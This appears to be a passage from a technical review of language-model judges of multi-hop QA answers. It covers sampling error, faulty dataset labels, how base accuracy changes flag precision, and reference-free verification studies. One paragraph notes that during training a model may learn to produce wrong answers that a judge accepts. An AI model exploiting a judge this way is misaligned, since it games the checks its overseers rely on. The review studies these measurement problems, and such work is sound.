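Small samples are even worse at revealing particular kinds of error. Suppose a judge makes a certain mistake on 1% of answers, such as rejecting correct dates in an unusual format. The chance of seeing at least one example in a sample of n answers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If no example appears, the 95% upper confidence bound on the mistake's rate is roughly 3/n.

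| Answers labelled | Chance of seeing a 1% error at least once | Highest plausible rate if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Finding an error is also not enough to measure its rate. Someone who checks 300 answers would probably find about three examples of an error that occurs in 1% of answers. That might prompt them to investigate, but the rate would still be very uncertain.

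The same problem affects recall when off-topic answers are rare. Gao and colleagues had 115 off-topic answers because their system often went off-topic. If a newer system went off-topic 2% of the time, 500 answers would include about ten off-topic ones. A judge that caught nine of those ten would have a recall of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 98%.

It helps to label flagged and passed answers separately. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 answers. If annotators read all 200 and find that 150 are off-topic, precision on this batch is exactly 75%. To estimate recall, they also need to read a sample of the 9,800 passed answers. If they read 400 and find two that are off-topic, the best estimate is 49 misses in all, for a recall of 150/199, or 75%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two cases. The interval for the number of misses runs from about 13 to 177,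 so recall could be anywhere from 46% to 92%. Annotators would have to read more of the passed answers to narrow this range, since they have already read all the flagged ones.

### When the labels are wrong

Researchers normally label answers as correct or incorrect, as opposed to off-topic, by checking for an exact match with the dataset's reference answers. Both the matching and the reference answers introduce errors.

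Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, measured how well exact match agrees with human labels. They had eight models answer questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and two other datasets, and labelled 1,288 of the answers by hand. Exact match had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best of three language-model judges, which had the reference answers, reached 0.85.

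The figure of 0.22 probably makes exact match look worse than it is. The sample included 161 answers from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the eight models, and none exactly matched its reference answer. Yet the model scored 61.0% by exact match on one of the four datasets and 34.2% on another. A random sample would almost certainly have included some exact matches, so this one seems to contain too many answers that exact match rejects.

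Gao and colleagues probably based their correctness labels on exact match. They count 155 answers as correct, which matches ReAct+'s exact-match score of 31.0% on 500 questions. Its score of 36.6% on the looser measure would be 183 answers, so up to 28 answers they count as incorrect may contain the right answer along with other words.

Accepting different wordings does not help if the question or the reference answer is faulty. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked 250 HotpotQA questions. They gave each question to several leading models and read by hand every question where any model disagreed with the reference answer. They discarded 66 questions as badly written and corrected the reference answers to six others, so 29% of the sample had a serious fault. The true share may be higher, because the method misses questions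 where every model agreed with a wrong reference answer.

In one example from Vendrow and colleagues, the question asks which Mexican and American actress Ethel Houbiers dubs into French. The reference answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault", so exact match rejects "Salma Hayek", the actress's working name. They added the shorter name as a valid answer and did not count the original as an error. Another question asks which river a large African bovine bathes in at the Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve. The reference answer is "Buffalo", which is the bovine, but the river is the Mwabvi. A judge that flagged "Buffalo" would be right, but a comparison with the dataset's labels would count the flag as a mistake.

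HotpotQA's creators had found that only 2% of the 100 questions they checked had no answer. The gap between 2% and 29% partly reflects different standards. Vendrow and colleagues wanted questions on which a perfect model could score 100%, so they discarded even reasonable questions if they had too many acceptable answers to list.

Other researchers have found similar problems. Ho, Huang and colleagues drew 200 questions from their four datasets and dropped 39 because the reference answer was wrong. Yadav and colleagues started with 240 multi-hop questions and six models, which would give 1,440 answers. They removed a quarter of these because the supplied documents did not contain the answer, leaving 1,080.

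Faulty labels account for a larger share of apparent errors as systems improve. *GRASP* (2026) analyzes 50 answers that a retrieval system apparently got wrong on MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop dataset. In six of them (12%), the error was in the dataset, where two things with the same name were mixed up, such as Atlanta in Georgia and Atlanta in Michigan. The system scored about 50% by exact match.

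On HotpotQA, Vendrow and colleagues attributed 91% of the models' apparent errors to the dataset, even after GPT-4o had accepted answers worded differently from the reference answers. The models were given the relevant passages and made few real mistakes. On the 184 questions kept after the recheck, OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes and the weakest model tested made ten.

Suppose someone tests a judge on answers like these, where 91% of those labelled "incorrect" are not real errors. A perfect judge would flag only the other 9%, so its measured specificity would be 9%. A judge that flagged half the answers at random would score about 50%. The test would therefore favour the worse judge on this measure, and a larger sample would only make the wrong result look more certain.

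The remedy is to have annotators read the source passages and to give them a third label for faulty questions or reference answers. Annotators will still make some mistakes, but fewer. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections to a set of mathematics questions with another team's, and the two differed on one of 100 questions. An expert on the other team had replaced the right answer to that question with a wrong one.

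Researchers should also report how many ambiguous questions they removed and how the judge performed on them. Users ask ambiguous questions too, so a judge that does well on a cleaned dataset may do worse in practice.

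## Why the judge spares right answers and misses two thirds of wrong ones

The Discriminator's task was to find off-topic answers, but Gao and colleagues also compared its verdicts with whether each answer was correct. They report counts for 498 HotpotQA answers, with correctness apparently scored by exact match:

| Answer | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 151 | 4 | 155 |
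| Incorrect | 229 | 114 | 343 |
| Total | 380 | 118 | 498 |

Several measures follow from these counts. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (correct answers passed) | 151 / 155 | 97.4% | 94% to 99% |
| Specificity (incorrect answers flagged) | 114 / 343 | 33.2% | 28% to 38% |
| Overall accuracy (verdicts that match correctness) | 265 / 498 | 53.2% | 49% to 58% |
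| Flag precision (flagged answers that are incorrect) | 114 / 118 | 96.6% | 92% to 99% |
| Accuracy among passed answers | 151 / 380 | 39.7% | 35% to 45% |

Flag precision is higher than the 83.76% measured against human labels because a flag counts as right here if the answer was incorrect for any reason, not only if it was off-topic.

Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is a fairer summary of the Discriminator's performance than its overall accuracy of 53.2%. Because most of the answers were incorrect, a judge that flagged every answer would have an accuracy of 68.9% but would be useless. J is 0 for any judge that flags correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, and 1 for a perfect judge. The Discriminator's J is 0.974 + 0.332 − 1, or 0.31. Four of the 118 answers it flagged were correct, compared with about 37 if it had flagged 118 answers at random.

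In this sample, a flag from the Discriminator was strong evidence that an answer was wrong. But the answers it passed were only somewhat more likely to be correct than answers overall (39.7% compared with 31.1%).

### The most that a perfect check could catch

The Discriminator's prompt covers only one kind of incorrect answer. A specificity of 33.2% would be poor for a judge meant to find all incorrect answers.

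The human experts labelled 115 of the 498 answers as off-topic. All 115 were among the 343 incorrect answers, so the other 228 incorrect answers were on-topic but wrong. A perfect off-topic detector would flag only those 115 answers. It would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 115/343, or 33.5%, with an overall accuracy of 54.2% and a J of 0.34.

The Discriminator's specificity was within half a percentage point of this ceiling. The figure is low mainly because of the question Gao and colleagues asked the judge, rather than how well the judge answered it.

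The Discriminator did not flag 114 of the 115 off-topic answers, though. It caught 98 of them, so the other 16 incorrect answers that it flagged must have been on-topic. Combining the two sets of results gives a fuller table:

| Answer | Number | Passed | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 155 | 151 | 4 | 2.6% |
| On-topic but wrong | 228 | 212 | 16 | 7.0% |
| Off-topic | 115 | 17 | 98 | 85.2% |

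The 16 could be 15, because the published precision implies one fewer flag than the correctness counts do. Either way, 212 of the 229 incorrect answers that the Discriminator passed were on-topic, like the year 1967 for the singer of "Tunak". Its task was to flag off-topic answers, so only the other 17 were mistakes at that task. A perfect off-topic detector would catch those 17 but miss the 16 on-topic answers that the Discriminator flagged for the wrong reason, for a net gain of one.

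The Discriminator flagged 7.0% of on-topic but wrong answers and 2.6% of correct ones. It may sometimes have detected that an answer was false, or some of the wrong answers may have been borderline cases that the experts labeled on-topic. The two rows contain only 20 flags, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Sensitivity is high because a correct answer is always the right kind of answer, and checking the kind gives the judge no reason to reject it. The four exceptions might be ordinary mistakes, such as a list of possible answers that was too narrow, or faults in the dataset, like the river question whose reference answer is "Buffalo".

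Gao and colleagues' heading for their discussion of these results says that the Discriminator "identifies 1/3 off-topic answers", but this should refer to incorrect answers. The Discriminator flagged a third of the incorrect answers and 85% of the off-topic ones, which it was built to find.

Other judges have similar rates for a different reason. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The judges recognized more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones, which the paper attributes to an "agreeableness bias". Those judges were supposed to catch every invalid output, so their low specificity was a failure at the task. Sensitivity and specificity alone can't distinguish a judge that is too agreeable from one with a narrow task, but the experts' count of off-topic answers does so for the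 Discriminator.

The highest specificity an off-topic detector can reach depends on the question type. Given the share of off-topic answers in the 2WikiMultiHopQA samples, a perfect detector would have a specificity of 39% on bridge-comparison questions and 11% on inference questions. A judge's specificity could therefore fall by more than two thirds from the first type to the second, even if it spotted off-topic answers equally well in both.

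Exact match also affects the result, because up to 28 of the answers it scored as incorrect may be correct. If all 28 were correct and the Discriminator passed them all, its specificity would be 36.2% (114/315), still just below the ceiling, which would rise to 36.5%. If all 28 were correct but included the 16 on-topic answers it flagged, it would have wrongly flagged 20 of 183 correct answers, and its sensitivity would be 89%, not 97%. Only reading the answers would show which case is closer to the truth, but the second matters a great deal for systems that are usually right.

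### How the value of a flag depends on base accuracy

Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit of identifying incorrect answers outweighs the harm from misjudgments. In their sample it clearly does, since the Discriminator flagged 114 incorrect answers and only four correct ones.

Part of this ratio is due to the system that produced the answers. ReAct+ was usually wrong, so there were many incorrect answers to flag and few correct ones to flag by mistake. The share of answers that are correct before any judging is the base accuracy, which was 31.1% here. If a is the base accuracy, flag precision is:

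(1 − a) × specificity / [(1 − a) × specificity + a × (1 − sensitivity)]

The fraction of flagged answers that are incorrect falls as base accuracy rises, because a smaller share of all answers are incorrect and flagged, while a larger share are correct and flagged.

Suppose a better system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and the Discriminator keeps the same error rates. It flags about 23 of the correct answers (2.6%) and 33 of the 100 incorrect ones (33.2%), so only 59% of its flags are right. If 950 answers are correct, it flags about 25 correct answers and 17 incorrect ones, and the share of flags that are right falls to 40%.

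| Base accuracy | Correct answers flagged, per 1,000 | Incorrect answers flagged, per 1,000 | Flag precision | Accuracy among passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.1% (ReAct+) | 8 | 229 | 96.6% | 39.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 166 | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| 70% | 18 | 100 | 84.7% | 77.3% |
| 90% | 23 | 33 | 58.9% | 92.9% |
| 95% | 25 | 17 | 40.4% | 96.5% |

A flagged answer is equally likely to be correct or incorrect when the base accuracy is specificity / (specificity + 1 − sensitivity), which is 0.332 / (0.332 + 0.026), or about 93%. Above that accuracy, a flagged answer is more likely to be correct than incorrect.

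The same calculation is quicker in odds. The Discriminator flags 33.2% of incorrect answers and 2.6% of correct ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 12.9. For ReAct+, a flag raised those odds from 343 to 155, or 2.2 to 1, to 28.5 to 1. At a base accuracy of 95%, the odds start at 1 to 19, so a flagged answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. A pass is much less informative, multiplying the odds that an answer is right by only 1.46.

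Accuracy among passed answers, shown in the last column of the table, rises at every level of base accuracy, even at 95%, where most flags are mistakes. This can be misleading, because at 95% a system that withholds flagged answers gives its users 25 fewer correct answers (925 instead of 950) and only 17 fewer wrong ones.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to show a wrong answer compared with withholding a right one. If the two are equally bad, flagging helps only while base accuracy is below 93%. If showing a wrong answer is three times as bad, flagging helps until base accuracy reaches about 97.5%. The calculation changes again if the system retries flagged questions, because a retry can replace a wrong answer with a right one, or the reverse.

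All these figures depend heavily on the four correct answers that the Discriminator flagged. The true rate at which it flags correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0% to 6.4%. Across that range, flag precision at a base accuracy of 90% falls from 79% to 36%, and the base accuracy at which half of flags are right falls from 97% to 84%. If the Discriminator really flagged 20 of 183 correct answers, as in the unfavourable reading of the exact-match labels, half of flags would be right at a base accuracy of only 74%. Gao and colleagues' sample was large enough to show that flags were useful for ReAct+, but not whether they would be useful for a system that is right 90% of the time.

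### Where recent systems fall on this scale

Some systems are now accurate enough that a flagged answer is about as likely to be right as wrong, although many are not. The system in *A-RAG* (2026), which lets a language model direct its own searches, reached 94.5% accuracy on HotpotQA, 89.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 74.1% on MuSiQue, as scored by a language model.

Accuracy depends greatly on which model answers the questions. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested A-RAG with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 1,000 questions from each dataset. With that model, A-RAG scored only 76.4% on HotpotQA.

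The size of the collection that a system searches also matters. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a search tool called IndexAct on about 20 million Wikipedia passages, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. That collection is closer in size to Gao and colleagues' than a collection of a few thousand passages would be, such as the 9,811 that *GRASP* pooled for its HotpotQA questions.

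The table below gives each system's score and the flag precision the Discriminator would have at that base accuracy if its error rates stayed the same.

| System | Scoring | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-RAG, from *A-RAG* | Language model | 94.5% → 43% | 89.7% → 60% | 74.1% → 82% |
| A-RAG with GPT-4o-mini, from Wei and colleagues | Language model | 76.4% → 80% | 55.2% → 91% | 42.3% → 95% |
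| IndexAct with GPT-5.4 nano, from Kim and colleagues | Language model | 71.8% → 83% | 69.2% → 85% | 46.2% → 94% |
| GRASP with Gemini 3 Flash, from *GRASP* | Exact match | 63.1% → 88% | 73.7% → 82% | 50.5% → 93% |

Only the first system's HotpotQA score is high enough that most flags would fall on correct answers. Out of 1,000 of its answers, the Discriminator would flag about 24 correct and 18 incorrect ones. On MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four hops, even this system makes enough mistakes that about four in five flags would fall on incorrect answers. Gao and colleagues' claim therefore still holds for weaker models and harder questions, but fails for the strongest system on HotpotQA, the dataset they used.

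Exact-match scores are not comparable with the others. On the measure that Gao and colleagues used, Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, got 60.2% on HotpotQA by running the original ReAct method with Claude Sonnet 4.6. ReAct with text-davinci-002 had scored 30.8%. A more structured method, in which the model keeps lists of confirmed facts, hypotheses and open questions, reached 66.1%. Part of the improvement over the 2022 model comes from an easier test, because Liu supplied ten paragraphs with each question and the model did not have to search all of Wikipedia.

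The choice of accuracy measure can move a system's flag precision from below 50% to above it. A-RAG scores 94.5% on HotpotQA when a language model grades the answers, but 88.0% when an answer must contain the text of the reference answer. For the same answers, flag precision would be 43% with the first score and 64% with the second. A stricter measure marks more good answers as incorrect, and whenever the judge flags one of them, the flag counts as correct. A developer who wants to know how many good answers the judge would reject needs the base accuracy that a careful human reader would find.

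The accuracy figure should also cover only the answers that reach the judge, because unanswered questions lower the system's score but give the judge nothing to read. On MuSiQue questions with four hops, Liu's ReAct agent got 42.0% right, but it used up its 20 turns without answering 17.8% of them. Of the questions it answered, it got 51.1% right.

### Why the error rates would probably change too

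The calculations so far vary the base accuracy but hold sensitivity at 97.4% and specificity at 33.2%. In practice, a more accurate system also makes different mistakes.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model also judged answers from all 15 without seeing a reference answer. When stronger models gave the answers, the judges passed slightly more of the correct ones but caught far fewer of the incorrect ones. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

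Zhou and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because weak models' errors are easier to see. Weak models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface-level errors, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it to a wrong answer. The drop could also have occurred because stronger models fail on harder problems, but the study limited this effect by measuring specificity only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

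An off-topic answer is the closest thing in multi-hop question answering to a surface-level error, since a reader can spot it without checking any facts. If stronger systems make fewer such errors, the maximum share of wrong answers the Discriminator could catch falls. The evidence is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues' judges assessed whether whole solutions were correct, while the Discriminator reads only a short answer and checks whether it is the right kind of answer for the question.

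The errors that *GRASP* describes also suggest that wrong answers are often of the right kind. Of the 50 wrong MuSiQue answers it analyzes, *GRASP* attributes 36 to reasoning, 8 to retrieval and 6 to dataset faults. In 23 of the reasoning errors, the model had enough evidence to answer correctly but reached the wrong conclusion. Recurring causes included picking the most prominent of several candidates and relying on the model's memory over the retrieved text, both of which usually produce an answer of the right kind. However, the analysis did not count off-topic answers, and 13 of the reasoning errors came from bad plans, which sometimes lead to answers of the wrong kind.

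A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that only 10% of a newer system's incorrect answers are off-topic, compared with 33.5% for ReAct+. If the Discriminator still flagged 85.2% of those and 7.0% of the on-topic but wrong answers, its specificity would be:

0.10 × 0.852 + 0.90 × 0.070 = 0.148

If specificity were 14.8% and sensitivity were unchanged, flag precision would be 39% instead of 59% at a base accuracy of 90%, and 50% at a base accuracy of 85%. The 10% is an illustrative assumption, as nobody appears to have measured the share for a 2026 system.

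Specificity could instead rise because newer systems sometimes abstain when they cannot find an answer. When Wei and colleagues gave their model a running checklist of unanswered sub-questions, abstentions on MuSiQue rose from 7% to 13% of all wrong answers, while wrong answers for which the system had never retrieved a necessary passage fell from 382 to 234. "I could not determine this" is not a possible answer to a question about a year, so a judge with the Discriminator's prompt would probably flag it. This would raise the judge's specificity without telling the user anything new.

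Sensitivity could rise or fall. Zhou and colleagues found that judges passed correct answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones. Judges often worked out their own solution to compare with the answer, and on hard problems that solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections the researchers examined. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by such judges, reports that a judge without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

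The Discriminator should mostly avoid this problem, because it only has to identify what kind of answer would fit. But a newer model might interpret the ambiguous phrase "possible answer" in the prompt as an instruction to solve the question, and it would then reject more correct answers to hard questions.

*Checking the Checkers* also warns that researchers have measured most judges' error rates on fixed sets of answers. During training, a model's answers change in response to the judge, so these rates may understate how often the model finds wrong answers that the judge accepts. The review adds that nobody has measured this directly.

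If a newer model flagged 1.3% of correct answers instead of 2.6%, and still flagged 33.2% of wrong ones, a flag would be more likely right than wrong as long as base accuracy stayed below about 96%. A perfect off-topic detector would never flag a correct answer, so its flags would all be right at any base accuracy. It would still pass every wrong answer that was on topic, and catching those requires a judge that considers whether the answer is true.

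## Asking whether the answer is correct without a reference answer

A judge that checks only whether an answer fits the question can't flag a wrong answer of the right type. Asking the judge whether the answer is correct allows it to flag such errors. For example, if the question is when David Beckham's wife was born and the proposed answer is "1975", the judge can flag it, provided it has learned that she was born in 1974.

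Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. Finding the factors of a large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them to confirm the result takes an instant. A birth year can't be checked this way, because an answer like "1975" contains no working to inspect. Other questions fall in between. When a question asks which Hall of Fame general manager Philip Savage worked under, recognizing the name "Ozzie Newsome" may be easier for the judge than producing it unaided.

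The judge may also have less information than the system it is judging. ReAct+ could search Wikipedia, while a judge given only the question and the answer has to rely on what it learned in training. If the search turned up an obscure fact, the judge may be unable to confirm it.

### When the judge does not know

If a judge can correctly answer 60% of the questions and always gives the right verdict on those, its error rates depend on its verdicts on the other 40%.

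| What the judge does when it does not know | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every plausible answer | 100% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Compares the answer with its own wrong guess, which never matches the system's mistake | 60% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Compares the answer with its own wrong guess, which matches the system's mistake half the time | 60% | 80% | 0.40 |

If a judge compares answers with its own guess and that guess is wrong, the judge flags every correct answer, because a correct answer can't match the guess. It passes a wrong answer only if the judge and the system made the same mistake.

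In this example, the judge's knowledge limits J to 0.60, and its habits determine whether its errors fall on correct or incorrect answers. Mistakes that the judge and the system share reduce J further. Real judges mix these habits. They also tend to fail on the same questions as the systems they judge, so they would correctly answer fewer than 60% of the questions that the system got wrong, which would lower the specificity in the first row.

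### P(True)

An early method of this kind asks a model for the probability that its own answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called this probability P(True). They obtained it in three steps:

1. The model answers a question. The program picks each word partly at random, so the model can give different answers on different attempts.
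2. A new prompt shows the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The program reads off the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" as its next output.

The Anthropic researchers tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct substantially more often than answers overall, and the gap grew with model size.

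The probabilities themselves were less reliable. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

The model was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when it was shown five of its own attempts at the question before judging one of them. This helped more on questions with short answers, such as trivia, than on questions with long answers, such as programs. For example, if two of five attempts at naming the third US president are "Thomas Jefferson", the model has some evidence about which answer it is more likely to give.

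Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. On trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.864. This means that a question the model usually gets right had about an 86% chance of receiving a higher score than one it usually gets wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The question alone therefore gives a good deal of information about whether the model will answer correctly, and a judge can use this information by flagging answers to questions that look hard, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

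### Choosing among one's own answers

Recognizing hard questions does not help a model choose between two answers to the same question. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can make that choice. A model answered each question several times, and the researchers scored one answer picked at random. They then showed the model all of its answers, asked it to choose the best, and scored its choice. If judging is easier than answering, the chosen answers should be correct more often than the random ones.

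They tested 14 models on trivia, mathematics, instruction following and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Choosing produced a statistically significant gain in only two cases, both on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Four of the TriviaQA results show the range:

| Model | Random answer correct | Chosen answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.2% | 56.4% |
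| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.9% | 80.1% |

Only LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo improved significantly. Using more worked examples in the prompt, or examples with written reasoning, made little difference for the LLaMA-2 chat models the researchers tested this way.

These results are weaker evidence against judges than they may appear. Choosing among a model's answers can't help when all of them are right or all are wrong, and a model tends to repeat its answers. Some of the tests also left little room for improvement, since GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% of the mathematical word problems right. The strongest models gained slightly on nearly every task, and these gains may be real even where they were not significant.

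In one variation, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers to TriviaQA questions with correct answers to other questions, so the options for a question about a person might include a city. Models then picked the correct answer much more often than they produced it themselves. They easily rejected the off-topic answers and had trouble only with their own plausible mistakes.

Later studies mostly returned to asking for a verdict on one answer at a time. They also began to report the two kinds of error separately and to compare judges on other models' answers. These results showed that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question and on which model answered it.

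### Difficulty, the answerer and the judge

Zhou and colleagues, cited earlier for their finding that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, ran the most systematic of these studies. They used 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics, one in college-level knowledge and three in reasoning. Each of their 15 models wrote 64 solutions to each of 4,444 problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average rate at which the 15 models solved it.

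They then took eight solutions by each model to each problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible, and had every model judge them. The judges read the full solution and wrote an explanation before giving a verdict.

Judges accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems in all three subjects. Specificity showed no clear trend, so judges were not generally better at spotting errors on easier problems. The exceptions were two reasoning models, whose specificity also rose as problems got easier. But like the other judges, they missed more of the errors made by stronger models.

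On some hard reasoning problems, judges did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to judges solving the problem first and then comparing answers. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then flags every correct answer, so its sensitivity is 0%. It passes the incorrect answer that matches its own and flags the other incorrect answer. If the two are equally common, its specificity is 50% and J is −0.5.

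This effect is weaker for questions with open-ended answers. A birth year, for example, has dozens of plausible wrong values, so the judge and the system will less often give the same one. A judge that guessed wrong would then flag nearly every answer, correct or not, so J on those questions would be close to 0 instead of negative.

Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but the size of the benefit varied with problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues compared models by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a judge that guesses. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On problems of medium difficulty, judging ability rose in line with solving ability. Even a judge that knew the right answer could miss a subtle mistake in someone else's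 solution. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points.

The judges were still useful for filtering out wrong solutions. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. When the researchers kept only the solutions that GPT-4o judged correct, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Filtering helped weak and middling models most, whose errors GPT-4o could often detect, and the strongest models least.

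None of the 12 benchmarks involves open-domain multi-hop search. Many of the problems outside mathematics are multiple-choice, and all the judges were shown the reasoning behind each answer. A judge given only a short answer such as "1975" can't check for contradictions or arithmetic slips, so it relies more on knowledge from its training. The effects may well go in the same direction for multi-hop questions, but the error rates measured on these benchmarks can't be applied to them.

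### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this dependence by checking whether each judge could answer the questions itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, and the researchers added 40 in mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200. Experts labelled the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, and the study dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear consensus.

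Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows their agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when the models had no reference answer.

| Judge | Kappa on questions it had answered correctly | Kappa on questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 |

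On questions they had answered incorrectly themselves, the judges agreed with the experts little more than they would by chance. The difference is clear for the first three judges, but for Yi 1.5 34B, the weakest of the five at answering the finance questions, it is well within the margin of error.

GPT-4o graded answers poorly on the questions it had got wrong because it lacked the knowledge to grade them, rather than because those questions were harder to grade. When it received an expert's reference answer, its kappa on those questions rose from 0.16 to 0.81.

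Krumdick and colleagues also had each judge use its own answer as the reference. When the judge had to pick the correct answer out of two, using its own answer raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it couldn't. The drop is only a little larger than the margin of error, but one would expect it if the judge compares answers with its own wrong one. Telling a judge to solve the question first therefore makes sense only if it usually solves such questions correctly.

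A developer won't normally know which questions those are. In their P(IK) ("probability that I know") experiments, Kadavath and colleagues predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. The results suggest that models can partly identify those questions, but the predictions were often poorly calibrated on kinds of task that the training had not covered.

Judges that don't know the correct answer are often too lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges tested in three languages tended to credit incorrect answers. Adding a reference answer changed up to 85% of the verdicts, depending on the setting, and generally brought them closer to human judgments. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when 12 judges rated responses one at a time, their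 ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

A judge's own knowledge can interfere with its scoring even when it has a reference answer. Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge had learned in training.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also flag an incorrect answer without finding the error. In *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini checked its own solutions to 200 competition mathematics problems and about as many graduate-level science questions, and a stronger model then examined its explanations. When GPT-4o-mini rejected an incorrect solution, its explanation identified the actual error only 25.6% of the time in mathematics and 25.3% in science.

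Telling the model to accept a solution only if every part had support raised these figures slightly, to 29.0% and 27.3%. The verdicts count as successes when calculating sensitivity and specificity, but the explanations would usually mislead a developer who relied on them to find out what had gone wrong.

The study's main experiments, which tested whether models check every part of a claim or only the most prominent part, suggest one reason. The researchers altered scientific claims, with the evidence attached, so that the most prominent part stayed true while a less obvious part became false. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims about charts but only 60.6% of these altered ones. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell less, from 92.5% to 87.7%.

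A judge has many chances to make this mistake on multi-hop questions, because the answers depend on a linking fact that they don't mention. For example, ReAct+ answered 1967 to the question about the artist behind "Tunak". If the question was about a song other than Daler Mehndi's hit, a judge that checked only Mehndi's birth year would accept the answer and miss the error in the link between the song and the singer.

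### Judging one's own answers and other systems' answers

Gao and colleagues used text-davinci-002 both to answer and to judge, which avoids the need for a second model. This does little harm in an off-topic check, because the model can detect that "Edinburgh" is not a language without having the correct answer. It is riskier when checking whether an answer is correct, because the gap in the model's knowledge that caused a mistake is still there when it judges.

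Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models of every size could classify a smaller model's answers as correct or incorrect more easily than their own. Part of the reason may be that smaller models make more obvious mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a model judging its own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges passed incorrect answers more often when the answers were their own than when they came from other models. The gap was especially large when the judges had no reference answer or used one they had written themselves.

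*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested models as judges of their own solutions, of solutions by other models in the same family, and of solutions by models from different families. Judging across families often helped most, because models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning. The results also suggest that as models get stronger, they become less effective at judging their own solutions and more effective at judging those from other families.

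This seems to conflict with the 2022 results, in which larger models were better at evaluating their own answers. A plausible explanation is that stronger models make different kinds of mistakes. A weak model makes many careless errors, which it can catch when it rechecks its answer. A strong model's remaining errors may come mostly from things it consistently gets wrong, so it repeats them when it rechecks.

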